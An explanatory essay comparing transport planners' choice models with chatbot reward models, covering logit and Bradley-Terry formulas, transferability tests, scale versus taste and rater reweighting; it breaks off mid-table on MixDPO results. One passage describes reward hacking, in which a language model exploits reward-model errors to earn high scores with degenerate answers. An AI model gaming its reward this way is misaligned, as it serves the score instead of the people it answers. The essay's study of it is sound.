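# Do preference models learned from one group of raters transfer to another?

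## What is a preference model, and what does it mean to transfer one?

A preference model is a statistical model of how people choose. It gives each option a number, called its utility, and converts the utilities into the probability that a person picks each option. Transport planners have used such models since the 1970s to predict how people will travel. AI developers use them to train chatbots. They ask people, called raters, to compare pairs of answers, fit a preference model to the comparisons, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Developers call this kind of preference model a reward model.

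In both fields, models are often used for people other than those who supplied the data. A small city that cannot pay for a travel survey borrows a model from a larger city. A chatbot trained on one group of raters' judgements answers users in countries where the developer collected no ratings. Whether a model still works for the new group has to be tested, and transport researchers have studied this question on and off for about fifty years.

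### One commuter, three ways to work

Take a commuter who can drive, ride the bus or take the train. An analyst knows how long each trip takes and what it costs. The analyst does not know that she likes to read on the way, or that on Thursdays she has to collect a child. Random utility theory deals with this ignorance by splitting utility into a part the analyst can compute and a random error that stands for everything else:

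utility = constant + (time coefficient × minutes) + (cost coefficient × dollars) + random error

The two coefficients are taste coefficients, the weights people put on time and money. The constant, which planners call an alternative-specific constant, is the average appeal of "bus" or "rail" that isn't explained by time and money. According to Fox and Hess (2010), in *Review of evidence for temporal transferability of mode-destination models*, it includes the effects of reliability, comfort and, for walking and cycling, climate and hills.

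The commuter takes whichever option has the highest total utility. Since the analyst cannot see the error, the best available prediction is a probability, and its formula depends on how the errors vary. Suppose they are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a curve that looks much like the normal bell curve and makes the algebra far easier. The result is the multinomial logit formula, in which V is the computable part of utility:

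P(car) = exp(V of car) / [exp(V of car) + exp(V of bus) + exp(V of rail)]

As a hypothetical example, if each minute of travel lowers this commuter's utility by 0.05 and each dollar spent lowers it by 0.25, the commuter would pay up to 20 cents to save a minute, or $12 to save an hour.

| Option | Minutes | Dollars | Utility from time and cost | Constant | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
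| Car | 30 | 6 | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | 49% |
| Bus | 50 | 2 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 18% |
| Rail | 40 | 4 | −3.0 | −0.4 | −3.4 | 33% |

In this example, the differences in time and money cancel exactly, so without the constants each option would get a third of the trips. The whole difference between 49% and 18% therefore comes from things nobody measured. This is harmless as long as the model is used where it was fitted. But in a city with heated bus shelters and a bus every four minutes, −1.0 is probably the wrong constant for the bus, even if people there weigh minutes and dollars in exactly the same way.

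The probabilities depend only on differences in utility. Adding 10 to all three values of V leaves them unchanged, so the analyst has to fix one constant (here the car's) at zero. Noisier choices shrink all the coefficients together, so a fitted coefficient reflects both people's tastes and how consistently they choose.

### From three options to two answers

Suppose a strike closes the railway. With two options left, the logit formula simplifies to

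P(car) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(V of car − V of bus))]

The gap in V is 1.0, exp(−1) is 0.368, and 1/1.368 is 0.73. The commuter drives with a probability of 73%.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Developers use the same formula to fit reward models, with two answers to the same question in place of the car and the bus, and the reward model's score as V. An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73% of comparisons. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the formula a binary logit model and traces it to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on logit choice. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from the same Gumbel assumption and name urban transport among the first uses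 of such models. The two fields therefore share an equation but differ in what goes into V.

A reward model computes V with a large neural network instead of the short weighted sum used in a travel model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Such models have between 350 million and 70 billion parameters. Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. The loss for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the preferred answer scored one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. *AI Alignment From Social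 Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as maximum likelihood under a random utility model, which is also how a planner fits a logit model to a travel survey.

The developer then freezes the reward model and uses it to train a language model, usually one that has already learned to imitate good sample answers. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, with a weight usually written β, keeps the language model close to where it started. In the ideal solution, which Zeng and colleagues give in closed form, an answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

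Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, a gap of one point in reward, and the language model was at first equally likely to write either. With β at 0.5, the value in one of Rawat's worked examples, the trained model picks A over B 88% of the time. A smaller β pushes the figure towards 100%. Every user of the chatbot therefore gets the raters' majority preference, in a stronger form than the raters held it, without being asked for their own. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it uses the same formula and, as Rawat notes, leaves open the same question of whose preferences count. If the labels come from an unrepresentative pool of contractors, the trained model reflects that pool and whatever implicit rule combined its votes.

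### Transfer and transferability

Fox and Hess found a definition of transferability in only one of the works they reviewed. The definition comes from Koppelman and Wilmot, who in 1982 defined a transfer as applying a model, information or theory developed in one context to describe the corresponding behaviour in another, and transferability as "the usefulness of the transferred model, information or theory in the new ...".

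This definition judges a transferred model by its usefulness. A model does not fail merely because its coefficients differ from those a local survey would have produced, since all models are simplifications and some difference is certain. Sikder, Pinjari and colleagues, in *Spatial Transferability of Travel Forecasting Models*, call perfect transfer an unrealistic expectation and think it more constructive to ask whether a model meets an acceptable practical standard. Usefulness comes in degrees, and researchers measure it with tools such as the transfer index, which compares a borrowed model's gain in fit with a local model's.

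Planners have standard terms for transferring a model. In *Guide for Travel Model Transfer*, a handbook for the US Federal Highway Administration, Rossi and Bhat (2014) call the place where analysts fitted the model the "estimation context" and the place where they use it the "application context." Using the model with no parameters changed is "simple" or "naive" transfer, and changing some or all parameters with data from the application context is "updating." The alternative to both is a "local model," which analysts fit only to data from the application context, even if they have little.

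Rossi and Bhat give three reasons why coefficients may not transfer. First, people in the two places may respond differently to time and cost. Second, the model may leave out something that matters, such as how sensitivity to cost depends on income, which makes its predictions less accurate when incomes change. Third, the surroundings may differ in ways that are hard to express as variables. In their example, a city with a wage tax in its centre has commuting patterns that look odd compared with those of a city without one, although residents of the two cities might feel the same about taxes. Better variables can help with omissions, but correcting for a true difference in behaviour requires data from the new place.

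They also warn against transferring single coefficients. An estimate depends on which other variables were in the model, so a time coefficient taken from one model and used in another may give the wrong sensitivity to time.

### Another place, another year

A preference model can be transferred to another place, another time, or both. A planner who borrows a model from another city can usually check it by surveying a few hundred local travellers, but no such survey is possible for a forecast of traffic in 2050. Every forecast is a transfer, because it applies coefficients from today's data to people in a later year. Rossi and Bhat call it an axiom of travel modelling that what people do today is a reasonable guide to what they will do in twenty years. Fox and Hess, who point to forecasting horizons of up to thirty years, complain that the profession had largely stopped checking this axiom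 while it built ever more elaborate models of current behaviour.

Researchers can only check indirectly whether today's model will last. They take two old surveys of the same area, fit the same model to each, and see whether the model fitted to the earlier survey would have predicted the later one. A good result makes it more plausible that today's model will last, but it comes from only one area and one period.

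Transfer between cities and transfer over time also carry different risks. Between cities, the hills, the weather and the punctuality of the trains all change at once, so there is reason from the start to doubt that the model's constants will transfer. Within one city, most of these conditions stay the same over time, and transfer depends on whether tastes and unmeasured influences drift. A model can therefore transfer well in one case and poorly in the other. Fox and Hess illustrate the effect on forecasts with a hypothetical prediction that 70% of trips in 2030 will be by car. Uncertainty about population and other inputs makes this 70 plus or minus 10 points, and imperfect transfer over time adds another 10, for a total of plus or minus 20. That total is the worst case, in which both errors go in the same direction (independent errors of that size would combine to about 14), but planners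 usually report only the uncertainty from the inputs.

Reward models are applied to new populations and to later periods, often both at once. A developer can recruit raters in a new country this month but cannot recruit the users of three years from now. This is less of a problem for chatbots than for transport planning, because nobody has to decide today how to train a chatbot in 2050, whereas a railway opened in 2030 will still be there.

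### Four levels at which a transfer can fail

Sikder and colleagues describe a hierarchy of what can transfer, which goes back to work by Ben-Akiva and Hansen in 1981. From top to bottom, the levels are the theory of behaviour, the mathematical form of the model, the choice of variables, and the values of the parameters. Lower levels are less likely to transfer, and a failure at any level weakens every level below it.

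The theory is that people choose the option with the highest utility, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A group's majority preferences can break this rule even when every member follows it. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce this cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fit to these votes would give all three answers the same reward and predict a 50% split for every pair, but the actual split is 67 to 33.

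The mathematical form can be wrong even when the theory is right. The logit formula implies that when the railway closes, its passengers divide between car and bus in the existing ratio of 49 to 18. In a city where most train passengers own no car, most will take the bus, and the forecast will overestimate the number of drivers. The Bradley-Terry formula has a similar restriction. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time, even if the raters' actual choices differ. Pooling raters makes the formula even less reliable. Rawat reproduces a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that a Bradley-Terry fit, with rewards linear in the features of the answers, can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

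A preference model may also transfer badly because it lacks a variable that matters in the new group. A travel model without income may predict well in the city where analysts built it and badly in a poorer one. A reward model learns its variables from the training comparisons, picking up whatever features of the text separated preferred from rejected answers. If the correct form of address for an older person never decided a comparison, for example, the model may have learned nothing about it.

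The last level is the parameter values. Two populations may care about the same things, but a minute is worth 20 cents in one and 10 in the other. Nearly all transfer research in transport tests this level and assumes that the levels above it transfer. Researchers in the 1970s expected even the parameters to transfer, according to Xie, Hillel and Jin (2021) in *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation*. Richards and Ben-Akiva argued in 1975 that a true model of behaviour should predict for other populations and places without any change to its coefficients. Later work found that some adjustment was almost always necessary.

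### Where the comparison with reward models is loose

A typical travel model has perhaps a dozen coefficients, each for a named factor such as cost or travel time. An analyst can check that the cost coefficient is negative, calculate how much travelers would pay to save an hour, and compare that figure with one from another city. The billions of weights in a reward model can't be interpreted this way. Two reward models can have quite different weights and still score each answer identically, so comparing the weights of a model fitted in India with those of one fitted in Brazil would be meaningless. Researchers have to compare the models' predictions instead.

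The options differ too. A bus is the same option in every observation, so an analyst can estimate a constant for it. A chatbot's answer has no label and typically appears in only a handful of comparisons. A constant common to all answers, or to all answers to one prompt, cancels when the formula subtracts one score from the other. In Rawat's worked example, the rewards recovered from preferences are off by −0.76 in one situation and by +0.10 in another, yet every predicted preference is exactly right. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons within prompts whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to a different one.

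Constants can still apply to a reward model when they attach to a feature that recurs across answers. Refusal is one such feature, since some raters may mark down any answer that declines to help, whatever its wording, much as some commuters avoid any bus. Position on the screen is another. If raters favour the answer on the left by the equivalent of 0.2 points of reward, they choose the left one of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Two groups of raters could differ only in such constants. Re-estimating the constants is among the easiest ways for a planner to adapt a borrowed model, but a reward model can be adapted this way only for features that someone has thought to label.

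Commuters' choices also differ from raters' labels because commuters choose for themselves and live with the result, while raters judge text on behalf of others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements made under instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry, and notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. When a reward model moves from one labelling project to another, the instructions usually change along with the raters.

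Finally, planners use their model to make a forecast, while developers train a language model to score well on theirs. An error in the bus constant makes a ridership forecast too high or too low by some number of points. If a preference model wrongly gives some answers high scores, training pushes the language model to produce more of them. Rawat describes the result, known as reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores with degenerate answers, and gives it as the reason for the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. That penalty limits how far training can exploit an error in the reward, but it doesn't correct a reward that fits the wrong people's preferences.

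## How can one tell whether a model has transferred?

To test whether a model borrowed from one place or year fits people in another, a planner needs a sample of those people's choices. The planner applies the borrowed model to the sample, then fits a local model with the same variables to the same sample. The difference between the two models' fit shows how much fit the planner loses by using the borrowed one.

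Planners usually measure fit with the log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all trips, of the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the traveller chose. If the model gave a commuter a 49% chance of driving and an 18% chance of taking the bus, the trip contributes −0.71 if she drove and −1.71 if she took the bus. A model that gave every chosen option a probability of 100% would score zero, and real models score below that. Developers train a reward model by minimising the same quantity, averaged and with the sign reversed.

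### The test statistic and the transfer index

Fox and Hess give formulas for the two most common measures. Both use log-likelihoods (LL) on the new data:

test statistic = −2 × (LL of borrowed model − LL of local model)

transfer index = (LL of borrowed model − LL of reference model) / (LL of local model − LL of reference model)

The transferability test statistic is a likelihood-ratio test. If the true parameters are the same in both contexts, it follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the model has parameters. A planner rejects equality if the value is above the 5% critical point. The transfer index, which Koppelman and Wilmot devised, has no set threshold for accepting a transfer. It is 1 when the transferred model predicts as well as the local one, 0 when it does no better than a crude reference model, and negative when it does worse than the reference model.

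In *Updating function model*, Sanko (2022) fitted a separate eight-parameter model of commuting by rail, bus and car to each of four surveys of the Nagoya area in Japan, using 10,000 trips per survey. Sanko then applied the models from the three older surveys to the 2001 trips. The log-likelihoods below are Sanko's, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

| Year of the model | LL on 2001 trips | Test statistic | Index, reference = equal chances | Index, reference = 2001 shares |
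|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | −6,521.95 | 3,611 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 1981 | −5,225.15 | 1,018 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 1991 | −4,801.79 | 171 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2001 (local) | −4,716.28 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With eight parameters the critical value is 15.5, so all three older models fail the test, and even the 1991 model fails it by a factor of eleven. Yet the 1991 model predicts almost as well as the local one. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the modes commuters actually chose was 61.9%, compared with 62.4% for the local model and 52.1% for the 1971 model. The local model's advantage of half a percentage point would persuade few planners to pay for a new survey.

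The test is strict because 10,000 trips are enough to detect a very small difference. With 400 trips, the same difference would add only about 7 to the statistic and chance would add about 8, so the 1991 model would pass more often than not. A planner could therefore make a model pass by surveying fewer people. The test also treats the borrowed parameters as exact, but they too have sampling error. If both samples are equally large, this error doubles the statistic expected by chance, which makes 31 a fairer threshold than 15.5. The 1991 model's statistic is still far above 31, so the difference between 1991 and 2001 is real but small.

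Early transfer studies relied on tests of this kind. According to Fox and Hess, by 1981 Lerman was arguing that researchers should ask how far a model transfers instead of whether it does. In the same book, Ben-Akiva called for practical criteria as well as statistical tests, although in 1975 he had jointly claimed that a true model needs no adjustment. Later results supported them. Badoe and Miller used models of Toronto commuting from 1964 to predict choices in 1986, and the test rejected equality for all seven versions of the model, including one with an index of 0.894.

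On any one set of data, the two measures rank borrowed models in the same order, as Sanko points out, because both depend on the log-likelihood. The index also gives a sense of how large the differences between models are, but this depends on the reference model. In the fourth column of the table, the reference is a model with all parameters at zero, which gives equal chances to every mode open to a commuter and has a log-likelihood of −8,159.63. Planners more often use a market-shares model, which uses the observed shares as every commuter's probabilities. In 2001 these shares were 25% for rail, 3% for bus and 72% for car, and the model's log-likelihood was about −6,880. This model is harder to beat because it already reflects how few people take the bus. With this reference, the 1971 model's index drops from 0.48 to 0.17, while the 1991 model's hardly changes. An index is therefore close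 to meaningless without its reference, and Fox and Hess allow comparisons between studies only where the reference model has the same specification.

Even an index of 0.98 does not guarantee a good forecast of how people will respond to a change. The coefficient for an hour of travel is −1.59 in the 1991 model and −2.60 in the 2001 model. If a new line made the train ten minutes faster, the 1991 model predicts that the odds of taking it would rise by 30%, while the 2001 model predicts a rise of 54%. A planner deciding whether to build the line should compare the time coefficients as well as the overall fit.

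### Why correct totals can mislead

Often there is no survey of individual choices in the new context, only counts of passengers and cars. The relative error measure needs nothing more:

relative error = (predicted share − observed share) / observed share

Suppose someone in 1991 had predicted that Nagoya's commuting shares would be the same in 2001, at 26% rail, 5% bus and 68% car. Relative to the actual 2001 shares, the errors would be +0.04 for rail, +0.67 for bus and −0.06 for car. The bus forecast was off by only two percentage points, but a bus company that relied on it would have expected two-thirds more commuters than it got.

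A model that transfers can still give a poor result here. As Fox and Hess note, a forecast can miss the observed shares because fuel prices rose unexpectedly, even if travellers' tastes stayed the same. To test the model itself, an analyst has to run it with the prices and travel times that actually occurred.

A good result can also mislead, because errors for different groups can cancel out. Suppose 10 of 50 commuters in the city centre drive, and 40 of 50 in the suburbs. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of driving predicts the correct total of 50 drivers, so its relative error is zero. But it predicts 15 too many drivers in the centre and 15 too few in the suburbs, so it would be useless for deciding where to widen a road. Sanko rejects the relative error measure for this reason.

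Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) note in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance* that the observed number of bus trips minus the predicted number equals the bus trips the model assigned to other modes minus the other trips it assigned to the bus. When the totals match, these two errors are equal, but both can be large. A multinomial logit model with a full set of constants always reproduces the shares in the data used to fit it. So if a planner re-estimates a borrowed model's constants on local data, a perfect match with the local shares is no evidence that the other coefficients transferred.

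Their remedy is a table of average predicted probabilities, with one row for each option people chose. In the example above, the model predicts an average 50% chance of driving both for people who drove and for those who didn't. A model that used the correct rates for centre and suburbs would predict 68% and 32%. Muñoz and colleagues find that models with similar log-likelihoods can have quite different tables, so this check is worth doing even when the transfer index looks good.

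Shares do not always mislead. *Criteria for selecting model updating methods for better temporal transferability* (Sanko, 2020) compared five ways of using old and new Nagoya data. With the full samples, the total error in the shares ranked the five in the same order as the log-likelihood did for every pair of survey years. Shares may be good enough for choosing among similar models of one city, but they are weak evidence that a particular model has transferred.

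### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the percentage of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. The measure is easy to understand, and it checks each comparison separately, so errors can't cancel out as they can in a total share. But it has other weaknesses as evidence of transfer.

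One problem with accuracy is that it ignores how confident the model is. Muñoz and colleagues repeat Kenneth Train's objection to the same measure in travel research, that it counts a prediction of 51% the same as a prediction of 99%. Suppose the scores of two answers differ by one point in every comparison, and raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, just as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If all the scores are multiplied by ten, the accuracy is still 73%, but the model now predicts that raters will agree with it 99.995% of the time. The transfer index of this inflated model is about −18, with a coin flip as the reference and the original model as the local one.

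Whether the scale of the scores matters depends on how the developer uses them. Some developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Only the order of the scores matters there, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing. In reinforcement learning with a penalty of fixed weight β, multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so training pushes the language model much harder towards whatever the reward model favours. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) warns that the error in a reward model's numerical scores can be far larger than its error in ordering pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the possible gap between the two errors grows exponentially with the maximum reward. The paper also raises the possibility that no true numerical reward exists beyond the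 ordering, if comparisons are the only evidence for it.

Accuracy also has a ceiling below 100%, because raters make inconsistent judgements. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) models a comparison as the true difference in quality plus random noise, both normally distributed. If the true differences typically are k times as large as the noise, the chance that a rater's label agrees with the true order works out as

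1/2 + arctan(k)/π

A reward model that ordered every pair correctly would score 85% when k is 2, 75% when k is 1 and 65% when k is one half, where a lower k means noisier raters. It could therefore score 75% with one group and 65% with a noisier group, even if the two groups had identical tastes.

Disagreement between raters further lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model can agree with at most 60% of them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a different target, called pairwise calibration. It uses a weighted set of reward functions, and the weight of those that prefer A should match the share of raters who prefer A. Here, a set with 60% of its weight on functions that prefer A would be perfectly calibrated despite the disagreement.

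A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing the model to one trained on the new raters' own labels. Suppose a reward model scores 75% with the raters who trained it and 68% with raters in another country. If a model trained on plenty of local labels reaches only 69%, the original model has transferred almost completely. If the local model reaches 80%, the original has missed a good deal of what the new raters care about.

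Developers have to test a local reward model on comparisons it wasn't trained on, because a network with billions of weights can memorise its training data. Planners fit and test their local models on the same data, which hardly matters with eight parameters and 10,000 trips. When the local model is tested on new comparisons, the transfer index can exceed 1, because a borrowed model may well beat a local one trained on 300 labels. The chi-squared test no longer works, because it needs a count of parameters, and Muñoz and colleagues note that this has no direct equivalent in many machine-learning models. Sanko's method of comparing forecasts does carry over in principle. Developers would resample the data 1,000 times, compare the two models' log-likelihoods each time, and call one better only if the 95% interval of the differences excludes zero.

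### A transfer report for reward models

The following list is an inference from transport practice, not a standard that developers have adopted. A full report on the transfer of a reward model would contain:

- A description of both groups of raters, including how the developer recruited them, their languages, the dates and the instructions. Otherwise a change of instructions could pass for a difference in taste.
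- Results on a random sample of comparisons by the new raters, with those raters and prompts kept out of all training. Muñoz and colleagues split their data by person for the same reason, so that no one's choices appear in both training and test data.
- Log-likelihood and accuracy for the borrowed model, a local model and a reference model, along with the transfer index. A coin flip is the easiest reference. A logit model that uses only the answers' lengths and positions on the screen would be harder to beat, and closer in spirit to market shares.
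- Results for local models trained on, say, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 labels, to show how many it takes to overtake the borrowed model.
- Repeated judgements of some pairs, both by different raters and by the same rater on another day, to estimate the ceiling on accuracy.
- A calibration check. Where the model predicts that 70% to 80% of raters will prefer an answer, do they? The developer should also recalculate the index after multiplying all scores by the single number that fits the new raters best. A large improvement would mean that the model had the order roughly right and the confidence wrong.
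- Relative errors for recurring features. If refusals win 20% of their comparisons with the new raters and the model predicts 30%, the relative error is +0.5, and the developer knows where to look.
- An interval for the index, from resampling whole raters instead of single comparisons, since one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

Testing a model on a new group of raters takes many labels, which are expensive to collect in a new country. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes a way to rank several reward models with fewer labels. Its method selects the pairs of answers on which two models disagree most and collects judgements only for those. Its experiment had 1,000 questions with five answers each, so judging every pair would have taken 10,000 judgements. Selecting five answer pairs for each pair of models gave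 nearly the same ranking as selecting 100, whereas rankings from ten random answer pairs varied much more from run to run.

A developer could use this method to find out quickly where a borrowed and a local model disagree, but it cannot replace the random sample. Two models that agree on 95% of comparisons will disagree on every comparison in a set drawn from the other 5%, and the transfer index for that set would not indicate how the borrowed model performs on ordinary questions.

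## When two groups choose differently, is it taste, noise or who was asked?

A model learned from one group can predict another group badly for at least three reasons. The new group may want different things, in which case the developer needs new labels. It may want the same things but choose less consistently, which lowers the scale of its choices and calls for a single multiplier. Or it may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, in which case the developer needs to reweight the existing data. Choices alone often fit more than one of these explanations, so a developer can easily pick the wrong fix.

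### Scale and taste come as a single number

The commuter in the earlier example lost 0.05 units of utility for each minute and 0.25 for each dollar. If people in a second city had the same tastes, but the random part of their utility had twice the standard deviation, a logit model of their choices would have coefficients of 0.025 and 0.125. Anyone who compared the two models' coefficients directly would wrongly conclude that people in the second city care half as much about both time and money.

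With scale written out, the formula for two options is

P(car) = 1 / [1 + exp(−scale × (V of car − V of bus))]

Doubling the scale and halving every coefficient changes none of the probabilities, so choices from one group reveal only the product of scale and taste. Analysts usually say that they set the scale to 1. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that this is just another way of saying that analysts estimate the product. The scale still exists, and the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, in *Multinomial logit*, warns its students that something may exist even if they cannot identify it.

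Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, complained that marketing researchers were comparing coefficients between data sets without a proper test, and proposed one. The analyst first fits a separate model to each group, then a joint model in which the second group's coefficients equal the first group's times a single multiplier. With eight coefficients per group, the separate models have 16 parameters in total and the joint model has nine. If the joint model fits almost as well, the groups have the same tastes up to scale, and the analyst can then test whether the multiplier differs from 1. If it fits much worse, the groups differ in taste.

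Ratios of coefficients avoid the problem because the scale cancels. A minute is worth 20 cents in both cities (0.05/0.25 and 0.025/0.125), which is why planners compare the value of time rather than the time coefficient. A reward model has no dollar coefficient to divide by, but a developer can keep its scores and multiply them by one number estimated from the new raters' choices, much as planners often do when they adapt a borrowed model.

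Suppose two answers differ by one point in every comparison. Raters with a scale of 1 choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and raters with a scale of 0.5 choose it 62% of the time. A model borrowed from the first group orders every pair correctly for the second, but it is so overconfident that its transfer index is only 0.08 relative to a coin flip. Halving all its scores raises the index to 1. Rescaling does not change the accuracy, which stays at 62%. So if a local model is clearly more accurate than the borrowed one at predicting the new raters' choices, an overall difference in scale cannot be the reason.

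A low scale can also mean that a group has weaker preferences, rather than noisier choices. Halving how much a group cares about everything has exactly the same effect on its choice probabilities as doubling how erratic it is. The distinction doesn't affect predictions of choices, but it matters to a developer who wants to weigh one group's wishes against another's.

### The same people in different proportions

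Suppose 70% of younger raters and 40% of older raters prefer answer X to answer Y. A pool that is 80% young prefers X by 64% to 36%. In a target population that is only 30% young, X gets 49% and narrowly loses. The result reverses only because the mix of ages differs, since taste and noise within each age group are the same in both cases.

The developer can fix this without collecting new labels by giving each younger rater's comparisons a weight of 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, and each older rater's a weight of 0.70/0.20, or 3.5. The weighted pool then gives X its correct 49%. HUMAINE, a project in which members of the public compare chatbots, weights its raters to census data in a similar way. New weights can raise accuracy because, unlike a change of scale, they can reverse the order of two answers.

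Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If 200 of a pool's 1,000 raters are older people and weighting raises their share of the result to 70%, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 390 raters drawn from the target population. Weighting also requires the developer to know who the raters were, and many preference datasets are anonymous.

A worse problem is that weighting assumes older raters in the pool have the same preferences as older people in the target. If only 20% of the target's older people prefer X, the true share across the target is 35%, but the weighted estimate is still 49%. More data from the original pool would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. To detect the error, the developer can ask 100 older people in the target. If the assumption held, about 40 would choose X, give or take five, so a count near 20 would show that it is wrong. The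 difference would then be one of taste, at least within this age group, and the developer would need new labels.

The choice of weights also affects how good a model looks. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on human comparisons and measured how strongly it favoured the answers preferred by people at each level of education. It tended to do worst for the education groups with the fewest comparisons. Averaging over all comparisons hides this because those groups have little effect on the result. Imai and colleagues also report an average that counts each group equally, which makes the problem easier to see. But equal weights don't match an actual population either, unless its education groups are the same size.

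### When half a pool's noise is disagreement

Suppose the developer doesn't know which raters belong to which group. For 70% of them, X is better than Y by two points, and for the other 30% it is worse by two points. Each rater picks their own favourite 88% of the time, so the pool picks X about 65% of the time. A single logit model fitted to these choices would estimate that everyone mildly prefers X, by 0.63 points, when each rater actually has a two-point preference for either X or Y.

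The same 65% could come from raters who all agree that X is better by two points but have a scale of only 0.31. Disagreement therefore looks like carelessness. A developer who responds by lowering the scale will get well-calibrated predictions for the pool but miss that almost a third of the raters have the opposite preference.

You can tell the cases apart by asking each rater twice, provided that they don't remember their first answer. If everyone has the same mild preference, or the same low scale, 45% of raters will change their answer the second time, compared with only 21% if the pool is split into two consistent camps. It is therefore worth keeping each rater's identity, or at least an anonymous code that links one person's labels.

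### Mixed logit, the planners' answer

Planners usually handle hidden differences between people with a mixed logit model, which lets each person have their own coefficients. The analyst assumes that these coefficients follow a distribution, such as a normal curve, and estimates its average and spread. To predict choices, a computer draws many sets of coefficients from the distribution, calculates the ordinary logit probability for each set, and averages the results. The 65% above is such an average, over a distribution with just two points. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) calls a mixed logit model with a finite number of types of people a latent class model.

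McFadden and Train also prove that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Train (2012) adds in *Mixed Logit* that the model removes the ordinary logit's restriction on how people switch between options. If the railway closes, for example, passengers who hate driving can move to the bus. But the theorem shows only that a suitable distribution exists. McFadden and Train caution that it gives no practical guidance on which distribution to choose, and that the data may not identify it.

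Repeated choices by the same person help a great deal in estimating the distribution of coefficients. A person's coefficients stay the same from one choice to the next, so the model multiplies the probabilities of all her choices together, then averages the product over the distribution. This makes it possible to distinguish 45% of raters changing their minds from 21%. If everyone judges the same single pair once, countless distributions fit the 65% equally well.

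When people face different options, an analyst can still learn something about the spread of tastes from one choice per person, but only with a lot of data and an assumption about the shape of the distribution. In *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods*, Chiou and Walker simulated consumers who each chose once among five options, with a true standard deviation of 2.0 in one taste. They recovered that value from 10,000 consumers but not from 50. With 50 consumers and too few random draws, the software still returned an estimate with no obvious sign of a problem. They also fitted a model to real choices of telephone plans, where the data could identify only the sum of two variances. With 2,000 random draws, tastes appeared to be correlated among the flat-rate plans but not among the metered ones, and with 5,000 draws the pattern reversed.

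Even many choices per person don't separate scale from taste. Suppose that travellers who put a lot of weight on time also tend to put a lot of weight on cost. People who mind delays may also mind expense, or some people may just choose more consistently, which enlarges both coefficients. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tried to tell these apart by giving scale its own random distribution, and compared such models on ten data sets. Hess and Rose reply that the extra distribution is only another way of writing a mixed logit with correlated coefficients. They attribute any better fit to its more flexible shape, not to isolating scale. Their view still seems to be accepted, since the Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 2 Session 2 B Mixed Logit* (2025) teaches that these models allow for differences in scale but cannot separate them from differences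 in taste.

Hess and Rose leave open two ways to separate taste from scale. An analyst can tie scale to something measured, such as a person's age or the difficulty of the task, or use evidence other than choices. Recent work on alignment has tried both, as well as the random scale that Hess and Rose object to.

### MixDPO: one direction, random strength

Direct preference optimisation multiplies the difference in reward by a fixed number, which acts as a scale. Imai and colleagues replace it with a random number, drawn from a lognormal or gamma distribution, and estimate the distribution while training the language model. They tested this on two small models and three sets of comparisons. PRISM has about 1,500 raters from 75 countries. Community Alignment is a multilingual set built around cultural values, of which they used the English part. Anthropic HH covers helpfulness and harmlessness,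 and they treat it as relatively uniform. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo chose the trained model's answer over the same model's answer before preference training.

| Comparisons | Model | Fixed scale | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
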